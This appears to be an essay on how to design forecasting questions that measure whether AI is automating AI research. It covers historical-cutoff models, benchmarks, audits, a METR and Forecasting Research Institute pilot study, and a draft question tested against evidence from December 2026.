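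A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on English text published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) found that later knowledge had leaked in anyway, including facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Such leaks can happen when an archive gives a modern document the wrong date, or when an old book has a new introduction. *Nature* reported that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

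Researchers can look for such leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a set of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 that evaluators use to check whether a model can recall anything that happened after its cutoff. But even if a model recalls no later wars or elections, its training data could include one page about general relativity, which would be enough to spoil Hassabis's test.

Telling a modern model to forget what it knows would be much cheaper, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead used extra training to suppress models' memory of well-known algorithms. The models then failed to reinvent nearly half of them, and the ones they did reinvent tended to be simple. Even without the extra training, preventing a model from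 writing an algorithm's name lowered its success by 19% to 39%, which suggests that it had been relying on memory. The extra training doesn't guarantee complete forgetting either, so some of the successes may have come from memory.

These failures are weak evidence about the best current AI, because the historical models are small. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens (word fragments) of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, but a cutoff of 1911 would leave less. Much of the text comes from poor scans. In their experiments, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions performed 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. An AI company could therefore have a method capable of finding general relativity long before it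 had enough old text to demonstrate this ability.

An evaluator must also decide how much help to give the model. Hassabis thinks asking the right questions separates great scientists from good ones, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). An evaluator who asks for a new theory of gravity has already supplied the question. Mentioning the elevator supplies part of the answer too, although Einstein published the principle behind it in 1907, so that principle would be in the training data for the 1911 test anyway.

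*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argued that a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's premises but couldn't form them. An experiment in July fits this view. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, and it produced a different wrong law of gravity for each. But in May an AI had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan called that real conceptual progress, even though the AI had combined ideas from existing mathematics. An unsolved problem is in one way a better test than a rediscovery, because there is no solution to leak into the training data. But solving one in AI research could advance the technology.

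The closest equivalent for AI research would be to train a model on text up to the end of 2016 and see whether it could invent the transformer, the design published in 2017 that most language models now use. The model would have far more text to learn from than one trained on text up to 1911, and every AI company already has the transformer. Success would still create a serious risk, because it would show that a training method could produce an inventive researcher from old data, and the company would have a strong reason to try the same method on today's data.

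### Testing the job in parts

Evaluators can also test the parts of a researcher's job separately. Chan and colleagues note that current benchmarks focus on software engineering and largely leave out coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue. Two recent projects begin to test these skills.

*Reconstruction* (2026) gives a model the list of works that a published paper drew on, with nothing from after the paper, and asks it to propose a research idea. A judge who doesn't know which model wrote the proposal decides whether it matches the paper's own idea. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tests a model's judgment by asking it to predict which of two ideas will do better on a benchmark, using results from 1,918 leaderboards. On ideas from 2024 or later, specially trained small models did at least as well as GPT-5.

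AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* precisely defines one part of AI research. Its superhuman coder has to write code and run experiments, but doesn't have to choose the experiments. With 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 of these agents for each of its human researchers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as a person. A resolver could check these numbers if the company revealed how it uses its computing power.

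An AI could pass tests on every part of a job and still be unable to do the whole job, so a question should treat success on all the parts as a warning level. The risk from such tests is small, but a team that builds a good test of judgment may speed up the research it wants to measure, because a model that can predict which experiments will work is a useful research tool.

### Records and public scores

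Checking companies' records of past work adds no danger, since the work has already happened. In April, METR sorted the improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun by whether people or AI agents had made them. It could do this because the volunteers' progress is public. Inside a company, auditors could do the same for the changes that went into its latest model. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a person's.

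An auditor could get some idea of what the agents would do without people by finding the longest stretches in which nobody intervened and judging the results. The sample would be biased, since companies presumably leave agents alone on work they expect to go well.

Public scores are the easiest evidence to get. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* includes questions about the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, and its traders gave a 96% chance that the time horizon would exceed 20 hours. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable, so such a question could resolve on a number that METR itself doesn't trust. Evaluators with limited staff may also publish late or not at all. METR warns that it may skip some models, so a question that uses its scores needs a second source.

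Thresholds on public scores also go out of date quickly. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader commented that there were only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. A question that used 33% as a distant milestone would have resolved within weeks because of a few solved problems.

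A question can also refer to a study that is already under way. Metaculus' *How much will using AI add to (or subtract from) the time* (2025) asked what METR's second trial with software developers would find. METR reported two figures, one for returning developers and one for new ones, and both probably understated the benefit. Such a question should specify which result counts and how it resolves if the study goes wrong.

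### Conditional questions and the pilot study

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens first. For example, if AI beats people at month-long research projects by 2027, will AI progress triple in speed? If the first event never happens, the platform annuls the question. Before anyone runs the test, the forecasts show how people would interpret its result, and sometimes they show that the result wouldn't change many minds.

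METR (2025) ran a pilot study of this kind with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight people with experience forecasting AI, five of whom also had research experience or an advanced degree in a relevant field. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

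The study measured progress in "effective compute", meaning how many times more computing power it would have taken to match a new model using the older model's methods. If effective compute grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, as Anthropic estimated, it grew by a factor of 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, over those six years. Fitting the same growth into two years would require an increase of almost 43,000-fold a year.

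| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more skeptical |

Learning that AI could do month-long projects would shrink the gap between the superforecasters and the experts from 12 points to 2.5, with nearly all of the change coming from the superforecasters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes forecasters' estimates as rising to 18%, which could suggest that the experts changed their minds too. The experts may have moved little because they already expected AI to manage such projects, or because they thought other constraints, such as computing power,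 would still hold progress back.

The RE-Bench result is useful for designing questions. Many participants already expected AI to pass the benchmark by 2027, so they would have learned little from a pass.

The groups disagreed far more about what faster progress would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use in one year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed that progress became three or ten times as fast. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, but the superforecasters were divided. The superforecasters also expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. Even a convincing full test would therefore leave much of the disagreement about danger unsettled.

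With only 18 participants, one or two people could have moved a median a long way, and on some questions the answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The definition would also be hard to use in a real question. No benchmark can compare models so far apart in ability, so the definition relies on an imaginary panel of experts to judge each model's economic value. METR saw signs that participants understood the terms differently.

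The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried the method on a real experiment, which tested whether language models helped beginners do laboratory biology. Before the results came out, forecasters recorded how each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates moved noticeably closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts.

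A question about AI research could do the same with an audit that someone has already planned. It shouldn't require a full test to resolve, because forecasters would then get scores or winnings only if somebody ran one, which would give them a small reason to want one.

### A draft question

The draft question below is an illustration and isn't open on any platform. It concerns the rate of progress, which auditors can estimate without taking people out of the process.

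| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Headline | Will AI double the pace of progress at a leading AI company by the end of 2028? |
| Event | For at least six months, the company's models improve at least twice as fast as in the baseline period, and AI's work on its research accounts for most of the increase. |
| Company | Any developer whose best model ranks in the top five on the Epoch Capabilities Index at some point during those months. |
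| Type of worker | Any AI that does research work counts, whether it assists people or replaces them. |
| Baseline | The same company's average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. |
| Accepted evidence | A public report by an outside evaluator that saw the company's internal data and took no payment from the company. The evaluator's best estimate decides. The company's own announcements and forecasts don't count. |
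| Resolver | Three people, named before the question opens, who own no shares in AI companies and don't bet on the outcome. The majority decides. |
| Secret systems | An unreleased model counts from the day most of the company's employees can use it. The evaluator may withhold confidential evidence if it publishes its conclusion and states how much depends on what is missing. Reports published before the end of 2029 count. |
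| Fallback | If an index disappears, the evaluator may use another that covers both periods. If nobody publishes a qualifying report on any leading company, the resolvers annul the question. |
| Ambiguity | If qualifying reports on the same company conflict, the latest one decides. If two resolvers think the wording can't settle the case, the question resolves as Ambiguous. |
| No new hazard | Nobody has to run a new trial. A result doesn't count if the company obtained it by giving AI more freedom, access or computing power than its ordinary work involved, or by weakening safeguards. Pauses for safety don't count toward the six months or interrupt them. |

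Some of these choices have drawbacks. The draft accepts redacted reports because a demand for fully public evidence might never be met. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's February risk report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that outsiders couldn't see. The extra year for publication helps with late evidence, but it also delays a "no" until the end of 2029.

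Under the last clause, a reckless demonstration can't turn a "no" into a "yes". A company could still relax its everyday safeguards for commercial reasons, and the resulting speed-up would count. The draft could exclude all work done under looser rules than those in force when the question opened, but that would leave out the acceleration people most need to hear about.

The writer should also check the facts a question assumes before it opens. In the Manifold market about 2026, the creator asked whether GPT-4o would remain free and later discovered that their access came from a paid subscription. The creator ruled "no", while one trader argued for annulling the question because the model hadn't been free when the year began.

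### Trying the draft on the evidence of December 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the only published report that seems to meet the draft's conditions. It covers about a year and uses the baseline that the draft borrowed from it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, so AI's share is probably large enough.

Two honest judges could still disagree about whether progress had doubled. The first goes by METR's main estimate of 1.9 and keeps the question open. The second rules "yes", arguing that METR's overall judgment of "about 2" is its best estimate because it took account of evidence METR couldn't publish. The first judge has the slightly stronger case, because "about 2" could easily mean 1.9 and the draft requires at least 2. But the draft never defines "best estimate", so the second judge isn't misreading it.

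Judges might also disagree about whether METR qualifies. It took no money from Anthropic but got free use of the company's models, which a strict judge could call payment. The draft should allow free access to models when the evaluator needs it for the assessment.

Changing one clause would settle the main dispute, and the direction depends on which clause it is.

| Change to the draft | Ruling in December 2026 |
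|---|---|
| The evaluator's main numerical estimate decides | Still open, because the estimate is 1.9 |
| AI alone has to double the rate | Still open, because AI's contribution comes to a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8 |
| Progress has to be only 1.5 times as fast | Yes |
| The baseline is the period before April 2024 | Probably yes, since the factor would be about 3.6 if Anthropic had followed the industry trend |
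| A company's statement that it has met its own threshold is enough | Yes, as of November 10 |
| AI has to be able to replace the whole research staff | Still open |

The first change is the best fix because it takes only a few words and both judges would then keep the question open. But it gives a lot of weight to a small difference between two uncertain numbers. Future evaluators could publish the probability that the true factor is at least 2, and the question could resolve as "yes" once that probability passed 50%.

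The second change suits a forecaster who cares specifically about self-improvement, since it excludes progress from hiring or more computing power. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the overall factor would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to double the rate. That is well within METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic might also have passed this stricter threshold already.
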